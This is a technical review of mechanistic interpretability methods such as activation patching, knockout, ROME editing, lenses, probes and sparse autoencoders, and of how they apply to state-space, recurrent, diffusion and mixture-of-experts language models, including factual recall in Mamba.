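# Mechanistic interpretability of state-space, recurrent, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

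## The tools built for dense transformers, and what four other architectures change

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, which computation produces a given output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers developed most of the field's methods on left-to-right dense transformers. These language models read text in order and use all the parameters of every layer to process each token (a word or a piece of one).

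State-space models such as Mamba, and other recurrent networks such as RWKV, use a fixed-size memory, updated at each token, in place of attention. Diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise the draft over repeated passes. Mixture-of-experts models run only a small part of their parameters on each token, and the part changes from token to token. Whether an interpretability method still works on one of these designs depends mostly on which part of the transformer it relies on.

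### The dense transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at position $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward network, or MLP. Because layers only add to $h_i$, researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

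The MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, which is called token mixing. A head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The match between the query at position $r$ and the key at position $c$ sets the weight on the value at $c$, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to position $r$. A mask excludes all positions after $r$. The weights form an attention matrix with one cell for each pair of positions, which a researcher can read or overwrite.

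### Following a fact through the network

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run, to measure how much that activation affects the output. Papers also call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to study where a model looks up a fact, such as the city that completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location.

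Their method takes three runs. In the clean run the model sees the ordinary prompt, answers "Seattle", and the researcher records every activation. In the corrupted run, random noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") makes the probability of "Seattle" fall. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researcher overwrites a single activation with its clean value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The indirect effect of that activation is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

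$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose "Seattle" has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run. The noise lowered the probability by 0.70 and the patch restored 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5. Meng and colleagues report only the restored probability, in percentage points, so their figures need to be divided by the total loss before they can be meaningfully compared with those for another model.

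Across 1,000 factual statements, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL lost an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. As a check, the team restored early states while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values, and the effect of the lowest layers disappeared. Evidently, the restored information had to pass through those MLPs to have an effect.

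Patching shows where decisive information sits, but not the route by which it reaches the answer. To trace that route, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used a method called knockout, in which they blocked the flow from one position to another and checked whether the prediction got worse. In a transformer this takes one line, because setting the mask entry $M_{rc} = -\infty$ before the softmax makes the weight from $r$ to $c$ exactly zero. They did this over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. When the last position could no longer read the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came from earlier layers.

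The team also zeroed the output of whole sublayers at the subject's last token, and found that early MLPs are mostly responsible for adding facts about the subject at that position. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 vocabulary items most strongly encoded there were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia paragraphs. In about 70% of predictions, the team observed attention heads near the top then extracting the one attribute that fits the relation.

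Together, the two studies give the standard account of factual recall in dense transformers, in which MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's last token and attention at the last position extracts the answer. Meng and colleagues emphasize MLPs in the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasize those in lower layers.

The account also fits some dense transformers better than others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the same kinds of test on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models behaved as expected, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, restoring the earliest attention layers had the larger effect. Holding those layers at their corrupted values barely reduced recovery, which seemed to contradict that result. But when the team zeroed attention outputs over five layers at a time, the early attention layers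 again had the larger effect. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so the two are probably a single exception. If a Mamba model recalls facts in an unusual place, the recurrence may not be the reason, since dense models also differ in where they recall facts.

Meng and colleagues went on to test their account by rewriting a fact. Their method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table from keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the average input to $W$ at the subject's last token, taken over several random preceding texts. An optimizer then searches for a value $v_*$, the output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle while leaving its general description of the subject nearly unchanged. The edit is

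$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the disturbance to other stored associations small. Multiplying out confirms that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The change is a single column times a single row, hence "rank-one".

On a standard benchmark of 10,000 facts, editing with ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Plain fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited matrix. It is more informative to test whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

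### Circuits, and why induction takes two layers

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The best-understood example performs induction, an in-context copying rule: if A was followed by B earlier, predict B after the next A. For example, if "Dursley" has appeared in a passage as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the rule predicts "urs" after the next "D".

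*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "urs" also records "preceded by D". The later head, working from the second "D", matches its query against that record, attends to "urs" and raises its logit. One layer of attention is not enough, because in the first layer the vector at "urs" holds nothing about "D" for a query to match. The heads therefore appear in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. This two-layer requirement is specific to attention and may not apply to layers that mix tokens in some other way.

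Tracing weights by hand is impractical in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. They studied 34 transformers and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Their evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as context grows) is causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones.

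Finding circuits by patching each connection in turn requires a separate run for every connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces those runs with a gradient estimate called edge attribution patching. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \nabla_v \mathcal{M}$$

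where $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $\mathcal{M}$ is a measure of task performance, and the gradient is the sensitivity of $\mathcal{M}$ to the input of $v$. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole model. The researcher sorts the connections by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

A linear estimate fails where the gradient vanishes. The obvious general-purpose measure is the divergence between the patched model's output distribution and the normal one. When nothing has changed, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient there is zero too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this by averaging gradients at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs, which takes more compute as the number of points grows. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the underlying problem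 as locally flat regions, where a causally important connection can get a score that is far too low. Whichever score is used to pick the circuit, researchers usually check its faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the output with that of the full model.

### Reading and changing activations

Other tools start from what a vector contains. The logit lens applies the model's own final step early, multiplying a normalized middle-layer vector by the unembedding matrix:

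$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}(h)\,W_U$$

On GPT-2 this gives a readable sequence of guesses that converge on the answer, but the method is fragile on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The paper's tuned lens inserts a learned linear map and offset for each layer, $\text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$, trained to match the model's final output distribution. Different layers may encode the same thing in different directions, and the tuned lens corrects for this. Even in a dense transformer, the logit lens can give a garbled reading of a layer that does hold a prediction, because the lens doesn't fit that layer.

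A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations $h$, such as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ for the probability that a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues note that probes can pick up features with no bearing on the model's own performance. Researchers use steering vectors to intervene on the activations. They find a direction $v$, often the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean on another, and add it during a run, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

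Probes and steering both require someone to name the property first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find the properties without that. The difficulty they address is that single neurons are often polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions and relying on few being active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train a small network to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary $M$:

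$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error and the second keeps most entries of $c$ at zero. Each row of $M$ is a feature, ideally a monosemantic one that responds to a single interpretable thing. To score features, the team had a language model describe each one from examples, then use the description to predict its activity on new text. In the residual stream of a small dense model, SAE features scored higher than neurons and principal components, though the advantage nearly disappeared by the final layer. Patching along SAE features also changed the model's answer on a name-completion task with fewer edits than patching along principal components.

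Later work has made these scores look less decisive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites experiments in which SAEs got similar aggregate interpretability scores on randomized and trained models in several settings. A good score on a new architecture could therefore reflect structure that does not come from training. The survey also cites a test of steering a model's output language, in which difference-of-means directions scored 84.5 and SAE directions 42.3, although the two used different layers. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction also deletes whatever the SAE missed, so careful researchers add that error back.

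Their survey also describes a problem with patching. A patch along a chosen direction can change the answer by activating a pathway that was dormant in the normal run, in which case the intervention succeeds but the explanation based on it is wrong. This problem is not specific to dense transformers.

### What the other architectures take away

Recurrent and state-space layers have no attention matrix. Each keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token, and later tokens get their information about earlier ones from that memory. *TokenGate* (2026), a method for dropping unneeded prompt tokens in Qwen3.5 models, can prune the stored keys and values of the attention layers, but it cannot remove one token from a recurrent state, because the state blends them all. Knockout can't be applied to these layers either, because they have no attention-matrix cell to set to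 $-\infty$.

Diffusion language models keep attention but lose the fixed left-to-right order. A masked diffusion language model generates text by repeatedly predicting masked tokens and keeping some of the predictions. Google's *DiffusionGemma* guide describes a variant that starts from a block of 256 random tokens and refines them in parallel, with attention running in both directions within the block. Geva and colleagues had singled out the subject's last token because, in a left-to-right model, it is the only subject position that can attend to the whole subject, but with bidirectional attention every position can. The model also recomputes its activations at every denoising step, a single pass that turns a noisier draft into a cleaner one, so a patch must specify a step as well as a layer and a position.

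A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that selects and weights a few of them for each token. The residual stream and the attention matrix remain, but a patch in an early layer can change which experts run later. A gradient estimate through the chosen experts does not capture this discontinuous change. Using ROME also requires choosing which matrix to edit from hundreds of candidates per layer.

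Developers already combine these changes in models that anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) are mixtures of experts that interleave Mamba layers with attention layers. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, activates 55 billion per token and selects 22 of 512 experts in each expert layer. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, studied in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), has three recurrent layers for every attention layer and uses 8 of 256 experts plus one shared by all tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has the same three-to-one ratio but uses a newer recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, which lowered loss in the developers' comparisons. DiffusionGemma is both a diffusion model and a mixture of experts. It was made by fine-tuning a left-to-right Gemma 4 model and can still generate left to right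 with little loss (Thakoor, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

The largest of these models is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 of its 93 layers as Kimi Delta Attention, and each token activates 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot has released the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream, which recurrent, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models usually leave alone. According to the announcement by Kimi (2026), its Attention Residuals selectively retrieve representations from earlier depths instead of accumulating them uniformly. The model therefore no longer has the simple running sum that the logit lens relies on.

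## How state-space and recurrent models move information between tokens

Researchers can derive an attention matrix from the equations for a Mamba layer's recurrence, although the layer never computes one. The matrix gives each link between two tokens a weight that they can remove, so knockout is possible in Mamba too. The matrix describes only part of the layer, and researchers have developed several attribution methods to try to account for the rest.

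### Inside a Mamba block

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, combined the design of earlier state-space models with the transformer's MLP in a single block, which the model stacks many times. Each block takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. Let $u_t$ be the normalized residual-stream vector at token $t$. The block processes it in five steps:

1. An input projection maps $u_t$ to two wider vectors, one for the recurrence and one for the gate.
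2. On the recurrence side, a short convolution replaces each channel (one coordinate of the vector) with a weighted sum of its values at the last few tokens. A SiLU activation, $a\,\sigma(a)$ with $\sigma$ the logistic function, follows. Call the result $x_t$.
3. A selective recurrence combines $x_t$ with information from earlier tokens and outputs $y_t$.
4. A multiplicative gate, $z_t = \text{SiLU}(W_z u_t)$, rescales each channel of $y_t$.
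5. An output projection returns the result to the width of the residual stream: $o_t = W_o(y_t \odot z_t)$.

Only the convolution and the recurrence mix tokens. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the convolution as a local memory, and anything further back has to come through the recurrence. That part treats each channel separately:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$, the channel's input and output, are single numbers, while the recurrent state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the input is added to the state, and $C_t$ sets how the output is computed from it. $A_t$ is diagonal, so each of the $N$ numbers decays independently of the others. Implementations usually add a term proportional to $x_t$ directly to the output.

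Earlier state-space models used the same three coefficients at every token. In Mamba they depend on the current token, mostly through a step size $\Delta_t$. The layer computes $\Delta_t$ as a linear function of the current input followed by a softplus, which keeps it positive. Then

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t \approx \Delta_t \cdot \text{Linear}_B(x_t), \qquad C_t = \text{Linear}_C(x_t)$$

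where $A$ holds fixed negative numbers learned in training, and the linear maps take in all channels at once. A large $\Delta_t$ pushes $A_t$ toward 0 and makes $B_t$ large, so the current token overwrites the state. A small $\Delta_t$ leaves $A_t$ near 1 and $B_t$ near 0, so the state passes through almost unchanged. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case ($N = 1$, $A = -1$ and a constant write coefficient of 1 before discretization) the recurrence becomes

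$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}(x_t))$$

With $g_t = 0.9$, the new state is 90% current input and 10% old state. With $g_t = 0.01$, it keeps 99% of the old state and takes only 1% from the current input. Here, keeping more of the old state always means writing proportionally less of the current input. In the full layer, $B_t$ and $C_t$ give finer control over what enters the state and what is read out of it.

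Gu and Dao tested how much of Mamba's ability comes from these token-dependent coefficients and how much from the gate. In their task, a model has to memorize certain tokens and ignore filler that appears at random intervals between them. A recurrence with fixed coefficients and no gate got 18.3% right. Putting the same recurrence inside the gated Mamba block raised this to 56.4%, while making the coefficients token-dependent gave 97.0% even without a gate. The gate acts on one position at a time, so it cannot change what information moves along the sequence.

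Training seems to make $\Delta_t$ act as a filter, at least in a simplified model. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one simplified Mamba layer followed by a small MLP, using synthetic data. They proved that gradient descent turns the vector that sets $\Delta_t$ toward the tokens that determine the label when those tokens outnumber the misleading ones. When both kinds are equally common and only their spacing differs, training mainly lowers $\Delta_t$ on irrelevant tokens.

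### The hidden attention matrix

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the missing matrix by unrolling the recurrence. Starting from an empty state,

$$h_1 = B_1x_1, \qquad h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \qquad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

Each earlier input appears exactly once, multiplied by its own write coefficient and by every decay since. Reading the state with $C_i$ therefore gives a weighted sum over tokens:

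$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right)B_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ corresponds to an attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. $C_i$ acts as the query, $B_j$ as the key and $x_j$ as the value. The product of decays has no counterpart in standard attention. Through it, the tokens between $j$ and $i$ also affect $\alpha_{ij}$, since any one of them can erase the state.

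For example, a channel with a state of size one might receive inputs 1, 2 and 1, with write weights 1, 0.2 and 1. The decay is 0.9 at the second token and 0.5 at the third, and the read weight is always 1. The state goes from 1 to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.3$, and then to $0.5 \times 1.3 + 1 = 1.65$. Token 1 contributes $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ to the last output, token 2 contributes $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, and token 3 contributes 1.00.

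There are several ways to remove token 1's influence on token 3, and they differ in their side effects:

| Intervention | Output at token 1 | Output at token 2 | Output at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| Cut only the link from token 1 to token 3 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Delete token 1's write | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Empty the state after token 2's output | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

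Cutting the link and deleting the write have the same effect on token 3 in this layer. But deleting the write also lowers the output at token 2, and that output may reach token 3 in the next layer. Only cutting the link corresponds to knockout in a transformer, and it makes knockout experiments on factual recall possible in Mamba. To cut the link, a researcher subtracts $\alpha_{31}x_1$ from $y_3$ and leaves the recurrence unchanged.

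Mamba's weights between tokens correspond only loosely to a transformer's attention weights. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so when an experimenter blocks one entry in a transformer's attention matrix, the remaining tokens get more weight. Mamba has no softmax, so its weights can be negative, and removing one leaves the others unchanged.

There are also far more matrices than in a transformer, because each channel has its own. Ali and colleagues count 384 channels in a small vision Mamba, compared with 3 attention heads in a transformer of similar size. The channels share their queries and keys and differ only in $A$ and $\Delta_t$, so their matrices have a common pattern. Ali and colleagues average over channels to get an overall map, so positive and negative weights can cancel out.

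### Mamba-2, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet

Recurrent layers in later models often store a matrix $S_t$ instead of a separate list of numbers for each channel. They add the outer product of a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ to this matrix, and read it with a query, $o_t = S_t^\top q_t$. The update rule determines the smallest part of the layer that has its own token-to-token matrix, and that part is the natural unit of analysis.

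| Layer | State update | Unit with its own matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ | Channel |
| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | Head |
| RWKV-4 | Running weighted average of values | Channel |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ | Head |

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, in which all the channels in a head, typically 64 or 128, share one $\Delta_t$ and hence one scalar decay $\alpha_t$. The whole head therefore has one matrix, and each entry is the match between a query and a key multiplied by the decays between their positions. Dao and Gu accepted slightly less expressive power in exchange for faster training. The shared matrix also clearly helps interpretability, because researchers can inspect and cut links between tokens head by head, as in a transformer.

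RWKV splits the work between two sublayers. Li, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of RWKV*, describe a time-mixing sublayer that does the job of attention and a channel-mixing sublayer that resembles an MLP. In RWKV-4, time mixing computes for each channel

$$wkv_t = \frac{\sum_{i<t} e^{-(t-1-i)w + k_i}\,v_i + e^{u+k_t}\,v_t}{\sum_{i<t} e^{-(t-1-i)w + k_i} + e^{u+k_t}}$$

and multiplies the result by a gate $\sigma(r_t)$. The key $k_i$ sets how strongly token $i$ counts, $w$ is the decay, and $u$ is a separate adjustment for the current token. Unlike in Mamba, the decay depends only on distance, and the weights are positive and sum to one. Cutting a link in RWKV-4 therefore forces a choice that Mamba avoids, between removing the token from the numerator alone and removing it from the denominator as well. The state consists of two running sums per channel. RWKV-5 replaces it with a matrix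 for each head, which moves the unit of analysis from the channel to the head.

RWKV-4 has a second route between tokens, called token shift. Before computing $r_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$, time mixing blends each token's vector with the previous token's. Channel mixing, the sublayer that looks like an MLP, does this too, so information can still move forward one position per layer even if an experimenter blocks all of time mixing.

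Gated DeltaNet changes how a layer writes to its state. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) compares Gated DeltaNet's update with those of other models. The layer first fades the whole state by $\alpha_t$, then erases some of what the state holds under the key $k_t$, and finally writes the new value there. The number $\beta_t$ controls both the erasing and the writing. Suppose the state holds the value 3 under some key, a new token arrives with the same key and the value 5, and nothing fades. Mamba-2 adds the two values and reads back 8. Gated DeltaNet reads back 5 with $\beta_t = 1$ and 4 with $\beta_t = 0.5$.

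Unrolling still gives one weight per head for each pair of tokens, but a token's contribution is now harder to define. With $\beta_t = 1$, removing the new value but keeping the erasure leaves 0, so by this measure the new token contributed 5. Skipping the whole update leaves the old 3, which would make its contribution only 2. Mamba's decay raises a similar problem, though it shrinks a state coordinate regardless of which key an item was stored under.

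Two refinements make the edits more selective. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, gives each key channel its own decay. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces $\beta_t$ with separate erase and write gates, so an experimenter could in principle switch off one and keep the other.

### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix that Ali and colleagues derived covers only the recurrence. The convolution is applied first, so "token $j$" in the formula is a blend of token $j$ and the few before it. The gate is applied after the recurrence and can reduce a strong link between tokens to almost nothing.

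Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the matrix to the other steps. A convolution is already a matrix multiplication along the sequence. SiLU is its input times $\sigma$ of that input, so they treat the $\sigma$ factor as a coefficient, and they do the same with the gate. For each channel, the block becomes

$$H = G\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

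where $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ and $G$ are diagonal matrices for the activation and the gate, and $\alpha$ is the hidden attention matrix. The same recipe works for Mamba-2 and RWKV.

Including the extra steps improves the maps. On a vision Mamba, the team masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is lower when the map finds pixels the model needs. The area fell from 17.3 with the recurrence alone to 13.3 with the full matrix. In another test, the team used the maps to separate objects from the background. The full version classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 75.1% without the gate and 70.0% without the convolution. Removing the activation made little difference. The bare recurrence scored 72.4%, better than the version that lacked only the convolution, so a partly corrected matrix can be worse than an uncorrected one.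 The masking result is more useful than this second test, because agreement with object outlines is indirect evidence about what the model computes.

$H$ reproduces the token mixing in one run exactly, apart from biases, but only because it is computed from that run's coefficients. Changing a token also changes the decays, write weights and gates, in ways that can't be predicted from $H$.

### Assigning credit for a prediction

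Attribution methods estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to Mamba. It starts from the output score and works backward through the layers, dividing the score among each layer's inputs. The total should stay the same at every layer. The team found that the simplest version, which multiplies each input by its gradient, breaks this rule at Mamba's SiLU activation, recurrence and gate.

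The gate multiplies two factors. If both grow in proportion to the input, the output grows with the square of the input. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9 but the gradient times the input is $6 \times 3 = 18$, so the relevance doubles. MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant. It also holds the $\sigma$ factor constant in SiLU, and $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant in the recurrence.

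The team tested the relevance rankings by removing input features in order, either from least to most relevant or the reverse. A bigger gap between the two results means a better ranking. On movie reviews with a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the gap was 1.157 for MambaLRP, 0.341 for a method based on hidden attention and about zero for a random ranking. The correction to the recurrence mattered most. In the team's ablation on the same dataset, leaving it out lowered the score from 1.978 to 0.577, while leaving out the gate correction lowered it only to 1.721.

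But this correction gives tokens no credit for selection. In the worked example, token 3 wrote 1.00 and halved everything that came before it. With the coefficients held constant, it gets credit for the 1.00 but not for the halving. A token that only clears the state would therefore look irrelevant.

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) keeps the token-to-token format. It follows each token's contribution through the convolution, recurrence, gate and output projection, and gives a vector for every pair of tokens in a layer. After the SiLU activation, the convolution's output can't be split exactly among the tokens that went into it, because the SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM applies SiLU to each token's piece separately, which introduces an error. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, this error averaged 0.21 over the first third of the layers and 0.57 over the last third.

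The error seems tolerable in practice. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a 50-token string, a task in which the correct links between tokens are known in advance. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision in finding these links was 0.86, against 0.49 for hidden attention. On the original Mamba, the same variant of LaTIM had a much smaller advantage, scoring 0.41 against 0.36. In translation, LaTIM matched human word alignments better than hidden attention when each method used its best layer, but MambaLRP did better than LaTIM when the methods combined all layers.

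Removing the activation makes the decomposition exact. When the team continued training the 370-million-parameter model without it, translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4). *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) had also dropped this activation, in a modified Mamba-2 block. Developers who want a more interpretable Mamba could probably leave the activation out with little loss in performance, though this doesn't help with models that already have it.

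In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) try to measure how much selection contributes to a model's output. Their method compares an input with a reference, such as random noise, and divides the difference in the output score among the step size, the write and read coefficients, the content and the direct path around the state. When several factors change together, the method splits their joint effect equally among them. On VMamba, an image classifier, the shares add up to the score difference almost to the limit of floating-point precision.

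Kakati and Puhan then checked the shares against interventions, resetting one mechanism at a time to its reference value. The correlation between a mechanism's share and the effect of resetting it was 0.29 for content, but $-0.09$ for selection and $-0.11$ for memory carried in the state. With noise as the reference, memory received 30% of the credit for the score difference, yet blocking memory throughout the network raised the score. The shares and effects agreed for very small changes, but not for changes as large as those in an ordinary patching experiment, where the mechanisms interact. VMamba has no output gate and a state of size one, so the numbers may differ in language models, but these results show that shares can add up correctly to the score difference without being causal.

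### Where to intervene in a block

Causal claims therefore need interventions, and a Mamba block offers more places for them than an attention layer does.

| Place | What a change there affects |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | Every step of the block, at this token and later ones |
| Convolution output $x_t$ | The content that token $t$ writes and, in the original Mamba, also $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ |
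| Step size $\Delta_t$ | How much of the old state survives token $t$, and how strongly the token writes |
| Write coefficient $B_t$ | What token $t$ passes on to itself and all later tokens |
| Read coefficient $C_t$ | What token $t$ takes from the state, with the state itself unchanged |
| State $h_t$ | Everything that later tokens receive through the recurrence from tokens up to $t$ |
| Single link $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ | One token's contribution to one output |
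| Recurrence output $y_t$ or gate $z_t$ | The block's output at token $t$ only |
| Block output $o_t$ | What the block adds to the residual stream at token $t$ |

Replacing the state removes only part of a token's access to its past, because the convolution still carries information from the last few tokens across the boundary. Circuit studies therefore have to treat the convolution as a separate route.

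Intermediate states are also hard to access in practice, because Gu and Dao's fast implementation never writes them to the GPU's main memory and recomputes them when training needs gradients. To read or patch $h_t$, a researcher has to run the recurrence in a slower form that exposes the state. Kakati and Puhan did this by computing the recurrence step by step and storing every value.

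## Locating and editing facts in Mamba

In the standard account of factual recall in dense transformers, MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's last token and attention extracts the answer at the end of the prompt. A Mamba block has neither an MLP nor an attention layer, so it isn't obvious where either step would happen. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) were the first to investigate this, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. They ran the same experiments on Mamba-2.8b, then the largest model in its family, and on Pythia-2.8b, a dense transformer of about the same size.

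### Two sites, but no counterpart to the MLP

The team used activation patching, but corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject instead of adding noise. For example, the clean prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" gives "basketball", and the corrupted one, with Pelé in place of Jordan, gives "soccer". Swapping subjects keeps the input natural, whereas noise can push a model into states it never reaches on real text.

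Across 400 facts from six relations, restoring the residual stream had a strong average effect at two sites. The early site is the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, where Meng and colleagues had also found one in GPT. The late site is the prompt's last token in the later layers, which is expected because restoring the final position near the top of the network restores most of the clean computation. The shift from the early site to the late one is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia. In Mamba, the state at the subject's last token matters up to about layer 46 while the state at the prompt's last token hardly does, and then the pattern reverses.

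The two prompts differ only in the subject, so the subject's last token might look important only because it is the last place where they differ. Meng and colleagues checked for this in GPT by corrupting one more token after the subject, and the early MLP effect stayed at the subject's last token. The same control would be worth running on Mamba. Meng and colleagues also showed individual facts for which the subject's last token had little effect, so the early effect holds on average but not for every fact.

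Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the recurrence output $y_t$, the gate $z_t$ and the block output $o_t$ separately, over windows of ten layers, to find out which part of the block is responsible. The recurrence output had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. The block output had a strong effect at both sites. The gate had a very weak effect everywhere, though it was stronger at the early site than at the late one. In Pythia, the MLPs act at the early site but not the late one. No component of Mamba specializes in this way, so patching doesn't show that the model retrieves facts in any one part of the block.

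The team then restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding one component there at its corrupted values. Before about layer 27, recovery fell most when they held the block output, less when they held the gate and least when they held the recurrence. The block output was bound to have the largest effect because it is computed from the other two, $o_t = W_o(y_t \odot z_t)$, so holding it fixed also blocks their contributions.

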